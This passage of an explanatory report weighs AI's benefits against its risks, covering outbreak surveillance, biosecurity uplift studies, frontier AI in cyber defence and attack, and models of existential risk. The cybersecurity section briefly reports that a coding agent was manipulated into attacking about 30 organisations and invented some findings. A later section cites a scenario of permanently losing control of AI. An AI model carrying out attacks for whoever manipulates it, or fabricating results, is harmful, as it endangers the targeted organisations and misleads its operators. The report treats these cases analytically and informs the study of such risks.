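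EIOS then tags each article by disease, symptom or other topic and identifies the places involved. The tagging has relied on rules about words and phrases in many languages, according to WHO's *Collaboration*. Before the launch of version 2.0, WHO and its partners were also developing software that learns from analysts' judgements to identify irrelevant articles, and a tool to transcribe radio broadcasts from places with little internet access.

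People then decide which events to report. At the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, the officer on duty reads a selection of the sorted articles each weekday morning, along with restricted reports from European and international health networks. The officer picks out any event that could seriously harm public health, is unusual, might spread across borders, might lead to limits on travel or trade, or is heavily covered in the German media. The officer then checks the event against official sources and judges whether it matters to Germany. Colleagues review that judgement at a daily meeting, and the events they approve go into a report to the health ministry.

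Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues tested this routine for two weeks in July 2023, using an older version of EIOS (*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, 2026). The team reported 20 health threats and found 16 of them through EIOS. The officers searched only 56 sources, which produced 1,138 articles. A wider search of over 1,000 sources found threats slightly sooner and missed slightly fewer, but it produced 35,546 articles. At 20 seconds per article, the officer's morning reading would have grown from about 40 minutes to almost 20 hours.

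AI that could read those extra articles reliably would make the wider search practical. Exploratory research suggests that AI can pull together scattered outbreak information faster than people can, according to the Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026). The centre, which helped develop EIOS, still thinks people should supervise such tools.

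### Why most alerts can be false

Sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks that a system catches. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that correspond to real outbreaks. Timeliness is how early an alert comes relative to either the start of the outbreak or its official confirmation. Specificity is the share of harmless signals that the system ignores, which matters a great deal because harmless signals are so common.

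Suppose a system examines 100,000 signals, and one in 1,000 reflects a real outbreak. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent and its specificity is 99 per cent.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outbreak | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No outbreak | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The system raises 1,089 alerts, and only 90 of them, about 8 per cent, are real. In general,

positive predictive value = (*S* × *b*) / (*S* × *b* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *b*))

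Here *S* is the sensitivity, *C* is the specificity, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all signals that reflect a real outbreak. Perfect sensitivity would raise the result to only 9 per cent, while a specificity of 99.9 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent. Better AI would therefore reduce the burden of false alarms mainly by recognising harmless signals.

As with flood warnings, the false alarms may be worth tolerating. If checking an alert costs $2,000 and catching an outbreak early saves $1 million, a health ministry would spend about $24,000 on checks for each outbreak it found. Staffing is the harder limit, because a team that can check ten alerts a week would have to ignore 90 if it received 100.

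Real surveillance offices face similar odds. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas, screens more than 2 million pieces of information a year. PAHO reports that it detected 1,418 potential signals in 2024 and that the region recorded 150 events, 92 of which proved to be genuine health emergencies or other acute events. So at most 6.5 per cent of the signals were real, and probably fewer, because countries also report events directly. According to ReliefWeb, analysts in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region detected about 30,000 signals between 2018 and 2022, of which nearly 700 needed further checks and 234 counted as public health events.

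### How much earlier the warnings come

In past evaluations, systems that scan news and other informal sources detected outbreaks between one day later and 20 days earlier than official reports, according to Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues in *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System*. The timing depended on the disease, the system and the region. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser and colleagues compared EIOS and a similar system, HealthMap, with official flu records and found that only 9.2 per cent of seasonal flu outbreaks were caught within a four-week window. Seasonal flu is a hard test because newspapers have little reason to report an ordinary flu season.

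Official reports are also a poor benchmark. If a ministry takes a month to confirm an outbreak, almost any newspaper will look impressively early, and a very early alert may concern something else. Shen and colleagues therefore propose an "early detection interval", which runs from the first genetic evidence that a pathogen has entered a country to the first detectable rise in official case counts. They assume that an alert after that rise adds little.

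Shen and colleagues found that the median time available for a warning about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 was 28 days across 117 countries. If cases double every four days, they multiply by 128 in that time but only by about 11 in the first 14 days, so an alert halfway through would be very useful. The study did not test whether any AI system used this time. Low-income countries had only 16 days, probably because their laboratories sequence fewer samples and so find the first evidence later. WHO wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours of their appearance, which looks extremely ambitious by comparison.

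Clinic records can also give early warning. In *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* (2025), Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues tested a statistical alarm on visits to public clinics across Brazil's 5,570 municipalities. The alarm compares each week's visits for dengue-like illness with those of recent weeks and issues a warning when the number is unusually high. This method is much simpler than machine learning, so it provides a baseline that AI systems should outperform.

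The alarm caught 76.6 per cent of dengue outbreaks, and 36.5 per cent of its warnings were linked to an outbreak. When the researchers defined an outbreak as 100 cases per 100,000 people, the alarm came before official detection in 48.5 per cent of outbreaks, compared with 68.4 per cent when they raised the threshold to 300 cases. The figure rose because case numbers take longer to reach the higher threshold, which leaves more time for a warning to count as early, and not because the alarm had improved.

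Two recent reviews cover the wider field, but neither establishes how well current AI performs. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* (Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie, 2025) reviews 67 studies and names earlier detection and more accurate prediction as the main benefits. It also reports persistent problems with data quality, opaque models and fitting AI into existing health systems. Many of the 67 studies are reviews or proposals, and one is about complications of high blood pressure, so the total is a poor guide to how many systems work in practice.

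*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) combined results from 34 studies and estimated a sensitivity of 64 per cent, a specificity of 97 per cent and a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are real) of 36 per cent. With that sensitivity and specificity, if one signal in 1,000 were a real outbreak, only 2 per cent of alerts would be real. The 36 per cent estimate is higher partly because it includes studies of common diseases, and its uncertainty range is 14 to 66 per cent. A community-based scheme for Ebola in Sierra Leone did much worse than most, detecting 30 per cent of events.

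These pooled numbers deserve caution. The studies date from 2002 to 2022, and many tested telephone hotlines or simple statistical rules. Zhang worked alone, and one table in the paper contains the stray words "Conversation History", which may be left over from a chatbot. None of these evaluations tested EIOS 2.0.

### Why tests on past outbreaks flatter a system

Researchers who test a system on old data already know that an outbreak happened. They can find the one early article that mentioned it and overlook thousands of similar articles that no outbreak followed. They can also try several alarm settings and report the best. Archives may include records that arrived weeks late, which a live system would not have had in time.

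An evaluation's results can also depend on which regions it covers. A Mexican dengue system caught every outbreak in its evaluation, with a positive predictive value of 83 per cent, but Santos-Silva and colleagues point out that only nine of the country's 137 endemic regions had the data needed to be included. Regions with complete data probably also have better clinics and laboratories. The Brazilian study avoided this problem by covering the whole country, and its results changed little between alarm settings.

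Adam, Osmaan and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* that accuracy is often lower in real-world use than in retrospective tests. They cite a system that combined several kinds of data, caught 83.3 per cent of outbreaks and typically gave 9.3 days' warning before official confirmation. They warn against expecting the same results elsewhere, because performance depends on the pathogen, the quality of reporting and who is missing from the data.

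A fairer test would record a system's alerts as they appear, before anyone knows which are real, and then what officials did. Shen and colleagues found too little data on when agencies verified signals or began to intervene. Without those dates, nobody can tell whether an alert that came ten days earlier led to a vaccination campaign ten days earlier or whether nobody acted on it.

### Privacy and the data a system may use

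Phone locations, internet searches and smartwatch readings might reveal an outbreak sooner than clinic visits do, but they also reveal where people go and what worries them. Removing names offers limited protection. In a town of 50,000 people with 100 neighbourhoods, health records might show only each patient's age, sex and neighbourhood. With 80 possible ages, there would be 16,000 combinations, or about three people for each. Anyone who also knew the date of a neighbour's clinic visit could often identify that neighbour's record.

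Consent is a weak safeguard here because phones collect data continuously and many people can't realistically opt out. Adam and colleagues also warn of mission creep, in which the police, border agencies or companies start using a system that a government built for public health. They would allow predictions about individuals for a defined purpose such as contact tracing, but want officials to show that the data are necessary, collect no more than they need and give people a way to challenge mistakes.

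EIOS and the Brazilian alarm raise relatively few of these problems. EIOS reads public sources. The Brazilian researchers used weekly totals for each municipality, so an ethics committee did not require individual consent. Totals can't show, for example, that all the new cases are on one street. But collecting more intrusive data can make detection worse if people who fear surveillance stop going to clinics. Phone data also miss people without phones, who may be among those most exposed to disease.

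A government should try public reports and anonymous clinic totals first. If it also wants data on people's movements, it should have to show how many days of warning that data would add.

### Whether AI makes biological misuse easier

The main worry about misuse is that a general-purpose model could give someone without training enough expert help to make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues tested part of this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some without. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), AI did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, though it helped them make modest progress on intermediate steps.

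This is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. Suppose 4 of 76 people finished a set of tasks without AI, and 8 of 77 did with it. The success rate would have doubled, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance. An earlier OpenAI study with 100 participants and an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, also found no significant effect, but they tested planning and knowledge, not laboratory work.

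AI helps far more with work on a computer. In another 2026 study that Chan and colleagues describe, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity-related digital tasks as novices with only the internet. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the best model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent. Neither result shows that a novice could do the physical work, which depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Some researchers think this barrier is overstated and report that newer models can give accurate guidance on difficult work with a live virus.

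Developers' own safety assessments have become more cautious since the models in the trial were released. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biological and chemical risk threshold, which concerns known weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate their danger.

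How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. A lone novice still has to do the laboratory work, while an organised group can combine AI's advice with its members' skills and equipment. Governments with weapons programmes already employ experts, so AI may add less to what they know, but even a small improvement could matter more for them. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers then showed in the laboratory that it worked.

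The evidence supports taking precautions now, though not the claim that a chatbot can turn anyone into a bioweapons maker. The trial tested models that are more than a year old, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

### Screening DNA orders

A digital design can't infect anyone until someone makes it physically, which usually requires synthetic DNA. Suppliers can screen orders for sequences linked to known dangers and refuse suspicious ones. AI-designed proteins exposed a gap in this screening, which updates have since narrowed.

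Screening can stop an order whichever AI model the customer used, provided the supplier takes part and its software detects the danger. The restrictions companies place on dangerous knowledge cover only their own models. Screening also places little burden on most biologists, who have no need for dangerous sequences.

### Where protection and danger share a capability

A government could restrict dangerous biological models without delaying outbreak detection, because detecting outbreaks takes different capabilities from making a pathogen. EIOS has to identify that an article in Portuguese describes an unusual cluster of fevers, and the Brazilian alarm has to detect that clinics are busier than last month. Neither capability helps anyone make a pathogen. Even if EIOS comes to rely on general-purpose language models, it will use them to read and summarise news, which doesn't require expert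 knowledge of how to make a virus.

Helpful and harmful uses overlap much more in research on pathogens. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The same predictions would be useful to someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous. An analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that 61.5 per cent of the advanced biological tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. New access rules would come too late for those versions.

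Early detection cannot fully replace these riskier tools. It gives health officials more time to isolate patients and trace contacts, whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. But stopping a new and highly contagious virus may also take a vaccine, and AI that helps scientists design one quickly is among the hardest to separate from AI that could help an attacker.

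## Cybersecurity: whether AI helps defenders or attackers more

Defenders and attackers in software security need the same ability because both search for the same flaws, whereas detecting outbreaks takes different abilities from making pathogens. Whether AI makes computers safer depends on who finds each flaw first and how soon people repair it.

### The structural arguments

The traditional view is that attackers have the advantage, because they need only one way in while defenders have to guard everything. Attackers can also afford to fail. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets into a network. A criminal who makes ten attempts has a 1 per cent chance of getting in, but one who can afford 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance, if the attempts are independent. AI makes attempts cheap. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, put the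 cost of one full AI attempt at a simulated attack on a company at about £65, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?*

Defenders have advantages of their own. A software company owns its code, so it can search for flaws before it ships a product, while outsiders often see only the finished program. Getting in is also just the first of several steps in most attacks. If an attack takes five steps and the defenders have a 30 per cent chance of noticing each one, they will notice the attack 83 per cent of the time. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, but a defender needs to notice only one step. (This helps only if somebody is watching and can respond quickly.)

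AI has helped both attackers and defenders. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group that had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check its findings because it invented some. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

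Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the scholar Rebecca Slayton's argument that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on what it costs each organisation to build and manage its skills. If so, the answer varies by organisation, and AI could help a large bank defend itself while making a small clinic less safe.

### Project Glasswing

The best evidence on defenders comes from Project Glasswing, a case of staged access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They could use it to defend their own software and open-source software. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports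 open-source software. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Anthropic did not give Mythos Preview to independent security researchers or to companies controlled from China or Russia. Its terms already barred those companies from all its models. The models these groups could use instead were much weaker. On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's best model at the time and 21.4 for a leading Chinese model.

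Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used this unequal access to estimate the model's effect. He counted the publicly recorded flaws in the products of 13 partner firms (the twelve and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. He then compared the proportional change in each group's count. If the partners' count tripled while the Chinese firms' count rose by half, the estimated effect would be a doubling.

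Relative to the Chinese firms, the partners' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month, from an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The increase also extended well beyond the memory errors that AI finds most easily. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, roughly doubled.

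Mosk found little sign that companies had produced the rise by publishing old flaws they had held back. The median gap between reserving an official number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that most of the flaws were new discoveries.

Outside researchers, many of whom earn rewards for each flaw they report, changed where they looked. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Some of the decline may be part of a trend that began before the launch. If the shift is real, companies that never had the model also get part of the benefit.

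### Repairs and attacks after the launch

The partners didn't become noticeably slower at fixing flaws, though more discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write repairs. Mosk measured this with flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a company about a flaw and when the company ships a fix. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. The groups that package Linux for users did not have the model, but they still typically shipped fixes within a day of publication.

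These figures cover only fixed and disclosed flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The extra disclosures across the 13 firms came to roughly 470 a month. At that pace, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, so there may well be a backlog missing from public records.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. In the most quoted result, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. But Mosk found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the partners with other large firms outside China.

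The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, or 1.4 per cent. If the firms then disclose 2,200 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.6 per cent, although the damage is the same. Mosk makes the same point and calls the decline suggestive. His counts can rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners, but not a moderate rise or fall.

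Attacks did not surge, and that still matters. Attackers can learn from each disclosure where a flaw is, and outsiders published working attack code for the new flaws about as often as for earlier ones. Yet attackers seem not to have exploited most of the additional flaws, at least in the first three months. The number of attacks may fall later, because attackers had probably developed many of that summer's methods before the launch.

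### Whether Chinese firms are a fair comparison

Chinese firms are a useful comparison group because none of them could join the project at any point, but they are otherwise very different from the partners. Before the launch, the average Chinese firm disclosed less than one flaw a month. Five firms, led by two router makers, account for about two thirds of the group's total. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they share abroad.

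Mosk deals with several of these problems. Because he compares proportional changes, a difference in size doesn't bias the result by itself. He found no sign that Chinese disclosure practices changed around April. When he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should. Allowing for the partners' existing upward trend reduces the estimated rise from about 120 to 99 per cent.

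It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from Mythos. Chinese firms lacked other American models too, so the comparison partly reflects access to American AI in general. The partners also shared up to $100 million in usage credits and had a well-publicised reason to look hard for flaws.

Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China and found a rise of only about 40 per cent, with weaker statistical support. This comparison stops in May, before the project expanded, and the rise relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in those early months. Timing probably explains at least part of the difference.

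The records of who found each flaw also cast doubt on how much of the increase came from Mythos. The partners' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws per firm each month to 32, which is the most direct evidence that the model worked. But this accounts for only a third of the total increase, or two fifths on a looser count. Reports by people outside the affected firm roughly tripled, and most of those people presumably didn't have Mythos, though some may have used publicly available models.

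The comparison is weakest for attacks. Attacks on Chinese products typically come to light 175 days after the flaw is published, while those on the partners' products typically come to light the same day, so a one-month window misses most attacks on Chinese products. Over three months, the study recorded eight exploited flaws in Chinese products and 59 in the partners' products. Compared with the 26 other large firms, the fall was not statistically significant over one month, but it was over three months, when it was again about two thirds.

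There is strong evidence that frontier AI helped large software companies find many more serious flaws, though the exact size of the effect is unclear. The evidence that it protected their customers from attack is much weaker. Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the patches.

### The NCSC's case that attackers gain more

In September 2026, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Martin (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI agent has a clear signal of success, which is whether it got into the system. A defender's agent often has no such signal, since a week without a breach may mean that the defences held or that nobody attacked.

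Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker loses very little when an attack fails. Defenders work on live systems, so a faulty repair can shut down the service it was meant to protect, and a person has to approve each risky change. Chismon advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts.

A small experiment supports the point about live systems. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 contests in which AI agents defended one machine while attacking an identical one. Defenders repaired a flaw 54.3 per cent of the time, while attackers got in 28.3 per cent of the time. But the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 per cent when they also had to keep the service running, and to 15.2 per cent when they had to keep every intruder out as well. Neither lower rate differed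 significantly from the attackers' rate. The contests used a model from mid-2025, so they are better evidence of why defence is hard than of the current balance between attackers and defenders.

When Chismon wrote, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. This was still broadly true on 3 November, when the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

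Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software built for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Some attacks disrupted services, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity, according to passages quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026).

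These attacks used no new weaknesses, but attackers could now work faster, more persistently and at lower cost. This matches the NCSC's earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems that lacked known security fixes. The agency also said that the attacks were fairly easy to detect because they were noisy, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

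The NCSC gave no figure for the rise. Some of it may reflect investigators getting better at recognizing AI-assisted attacks. Still, the agency handles serious incidents and has no obvious reason to invent a trend whose absence it had reported only weeks earlier.

The NCSC's report is consistent with Mosk's findings because the two cover different attacks. Mosk counted attacks on newly disclosed flaws in the products of a few very large companies. The NCSC described attacks on organisations of every kind through weaknesses they could already have fixed. AI can help Microsoft remove flaws from its software and also help criminals find businesses that haven't installed its updates.

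Defenders' head start may also be short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two leading Chinese models performed as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. In July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

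Those closed models have improved too. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two models solved the hardest hacking test the institute had built. They may not do as well in a real attack. The agency now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Working that quickly leaves little time for the human checks that Chismon considers necessary.

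### How unpatched flaws accumulate

Both sides of the argument depend on how quickly repairs follow discoveries. A simple rule from the mathematics of queues connects them:

unpatched flaws = *f* × *t*

The number of unpatched flaws at any time is *f* × *t*, where *f* is the number of flaws found each week and *t* is the average repair time in weeks. A company that finds 5 flaws a week and takes 4 weeks to repair each one has 20 unpatched flaws. If AI quadruples the number of flaws found each week and repair time stays the same, the total rises to 80. To get back to 20, the company would have to cut its repair time to one week.

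The rule assumes that repairs keep up with the discovery of flaws. If the company's engineers can repair at most 10 flaws a week and AI finds 20, the queue grows by 10 every week and reaches 520 after a year. According to The Record, the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that have been hidden for years.

Finding flaws faster can help defenders even if it lengthens the repair queue, because flaws are also dangerous before defenders find them. Suppose a program contains 2,000 hidden flaws and its developers add no new ones. Finding them all takes nearly eight years at 5 a week, but less than two if AI raises the rate to 20. If every repair takes four weeks, known flaws stay unpatched for the same time in both cases, but with AI the last hidden flaw is found almost six years sooner. This is the best argument that AI will eventually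 favour defenders.

The argument fails if new flaws keep arriving. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) modelled this case in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, with attacks increasing as the number of unpatched flaws grows. They then supposed that AI quadrupled the rates of new flaws, repairs and attacks.

| Scenario | New flaws | Successful attacks | Share of flaws exploited |
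|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 8.24 | 41% |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 13.23 | 66% |

The first two columns of numbers are per unit of time. When both sides speed up equally, the average number of unpatched flaws and the share that attackers exploit stay the same, but attackers exploit four times as many flaws in the same time. Defenders who only match the attackers' speedup therefore face more attacks than before. These inputs are illustrative, and real attackers exploit a far smaller share of disclosed flaws than in this example.

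Much therefore depends on whether AI helps remove old flaws faster than people create new ones. There is no sign yet that the old flaws are running out. In October 2026 alone, developers patched more than 1,000 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that people with little expertise are now using AI to write poor code, some of which is entering the programs businesses rely on.

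The queueing rule favors faster repair but doesn't account for the risk that a hurried repair will break something else. Suppose one untested repair in 200 shuts down a service, and testing catches all of these but adds a week. A company that installs 20 untested repairs a week would have an outage about every ten weeks. Testing them would prevent these outages but leave 20 more flaws unpatched at any time.

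### Who gets left behind

A software patch protects only the people who install it. Suppose flaws are discovered faster, and the number of patches published each week for software used by both a bank and a small clinic rises from 5 to 20. The bank installs each patch within a week, so the number of known flaws in its systems at any time rises from 5 to 20. The clinic has one part-time technician and takes 12 weeks, so its number rises from 60 to 240. The gap between them grows from 55 flaws to 220, and the flaws the clinic has yet to patch are public knowledge.

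The clinic may also run old equipment that its maker no longer patches, and it can't easily test updates before installing them. Today's AI attacks are noisy, which makes them easier to detect, but the clinic gains little from this because it has no staff watching for intruders at night. Criminals once had reason to ignore such a small target because a skilled hacker's time was expensive, but they have less reason to when an automated attack costs a few pounds.

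Organisations that use AI and automation heavily in their security save over $2 million per breach on average, according to IBM research cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Part of that saving probably reflects the money and staff these organisations already had. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, but a clinic that bought cheap systems may have had no money for better ones.

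A similar gap is opening between countries. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control, because it gives a strategic technology to firms in some countries and withholds it from firms in others. But both the benefits and the risks cross borders. A Chinese company that installs Microsoft's fixes benefits from Microsoft's access to Mythos. Attackers also build large networks of infected devices by exploiting flaws in Chinese routers, which people in many countries own. Withholding defensive tools from the companies that make these routers may therefore leave Americans and Europeans less safe too.

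Friendly countries can lose access too. When the US government restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Foreign users got the more widely used model back on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, keep open-weight models in reserve and continue to invest in basic security.

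Most under-resourced organisations should probably fund basic security first. The attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited weaknesses that the victims could have fixed without AI, and a clinic 12 weeks behind on updates would gain little from a model that finds more flaws.

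## How to weigh the risks AI removes against the risks it adds

AI can prevent some disasters and cause others, so anyone deciding how fast to develop it needs a way to compare the two. Economists and philosophers have built several such models. Most of them deal with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. A government can use these models to find out which assumptions most affect the answer, but not how likely such disasters are.

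### The net-risk calculation

The simplest test is whether AI removes more risk than it adds. Over a given period, it lowers total risk if

*R* × *k* × *n* > *A*

Here *R* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe from other causes, *k* is the share of that risk AI would remove, *n* is the number of years the benefit lasts, and *A* is the one-off risk people take by building the AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and that AI would halve that chance but building it carries a one-off 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. AI would then remove 0.1 percentage points of risk a year and offset its own risk after about 20 years.

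People can also wait. A five-year delay leaves the other dangers at full strength for five more years, which adds 0.5 percentage points of risk. The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the one-off risk from 2 per cent to below 1.5 per cent. If safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year, it falls to about 1.2 per cent after five years, and waiting lowers the total risk. If research reduces it by only a twentieth each year, it falls to about 1.55 per cent, and waiting slightly raises the total. Supporters of light rules are right that delay adds risk, but whether to wait also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the one-off risk.

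### One-off and continuing risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as a dangerous condition does. Two hostile nuclear powers, for example, could go to war in any year, so the total risk grows the longer their standoff continues. A step risk, which other writers call a transition risk, comes from making a change, such as switching on a more powerful AI whose behaviour nobody yet knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares the two to the dangers a climber faces, with one risk for each day spent high up and another for each stretch climbed.

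Slowing AI down prolongs the state risks, which build up over time, and doesn't by itself reduce the step risks, which come with each advance. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make the next step safer. A complete pause postpones the next step but leaves existing models as dangerous as before.

AI can add both a one-off risk and a continuing yearly risk. In the earlier example, if everyday use of AI added 0.05 points of risk a year, AI's net yearly benefit would halve, and it would take 40 years to offset the one-off risk. If everyday use added 0.1 points a year, AI would never offset the one-off risk. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether most of the danger has passed once a powerful system has been running safely for a while.

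Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calculates when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, assuming that a successful launch would end all other extinction risk. In this model, it is better to wait as long as another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than that year's other dangers would lower humanity's chance of survival. If those dangers carry a 0.1 per cent extinction risk a year and safety work cuts the risk of a failed launch by a tenth each year, it is best to launch when the risk of failure has fallen to about 1 per cent.

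A government that fears for its survival may not wait that long. If it sees a 1 per cent chance each year that an enemy will destroy it, the same rule favours launching once the launch risk falls to about 9 per cent. Binder points out that sharing a safety technique can therefore increase the danger. If the technique cuts the launch risk from 12 to 8 per cent, the government launches, although humanity would do better to wait.

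The balance between these risks depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk from AI, which nobody has measured. Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI. In Gan's model, a lab could reduce this to 8 per cent by putting all its computing power into safety research before developing stronger models. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value they get from AI over five years. This works only if safety research at full effort halves the risk roughly every four months. If research is much less productive, the lab can't keep the monthly risk under a strict limit without falling more than a year behind schedule.

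### Jones on income and survival

The economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is then worth it as long as

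growth rate ÷ extinction risk > value of a year of life

At the start, the left side is 10 and the right side is 6, so people should use the AI. If the extinction risk were 2 per cent, the left side would be 5, which is less than 6, so they should never start using it.

The right side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. When they should stop the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another standard assumption, in which extra income loses its value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

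### When AI also saves lives

In a second version of the model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, with and without a medical revolution that halves the death rate and so raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra income loses its value | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited income, same death rate | Unlimited income, death rate halved |
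|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Fastest | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer, but longer lives change it greatly. Extra income soon stops adding much to well-being, whereas extra years of life are comparable with the years people would lose in a catastrophe. Jones effectively discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, which makes a life expectancy of 100 years worth about 50 years today and one of 200 years worth about 67. Raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years is therefore worth any extinction risk below 25 per cent, even if nobody gets richer.

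The life-saving uses of AI with the best evidence so far are on a far smaller scale. The World Bank estimated that fully upgrading weather warnings in developing countries would save 23,000 lives a year, or about 0.04 per cent of the world's deaths. The high limits in the table apply only if AI transforms medicine.

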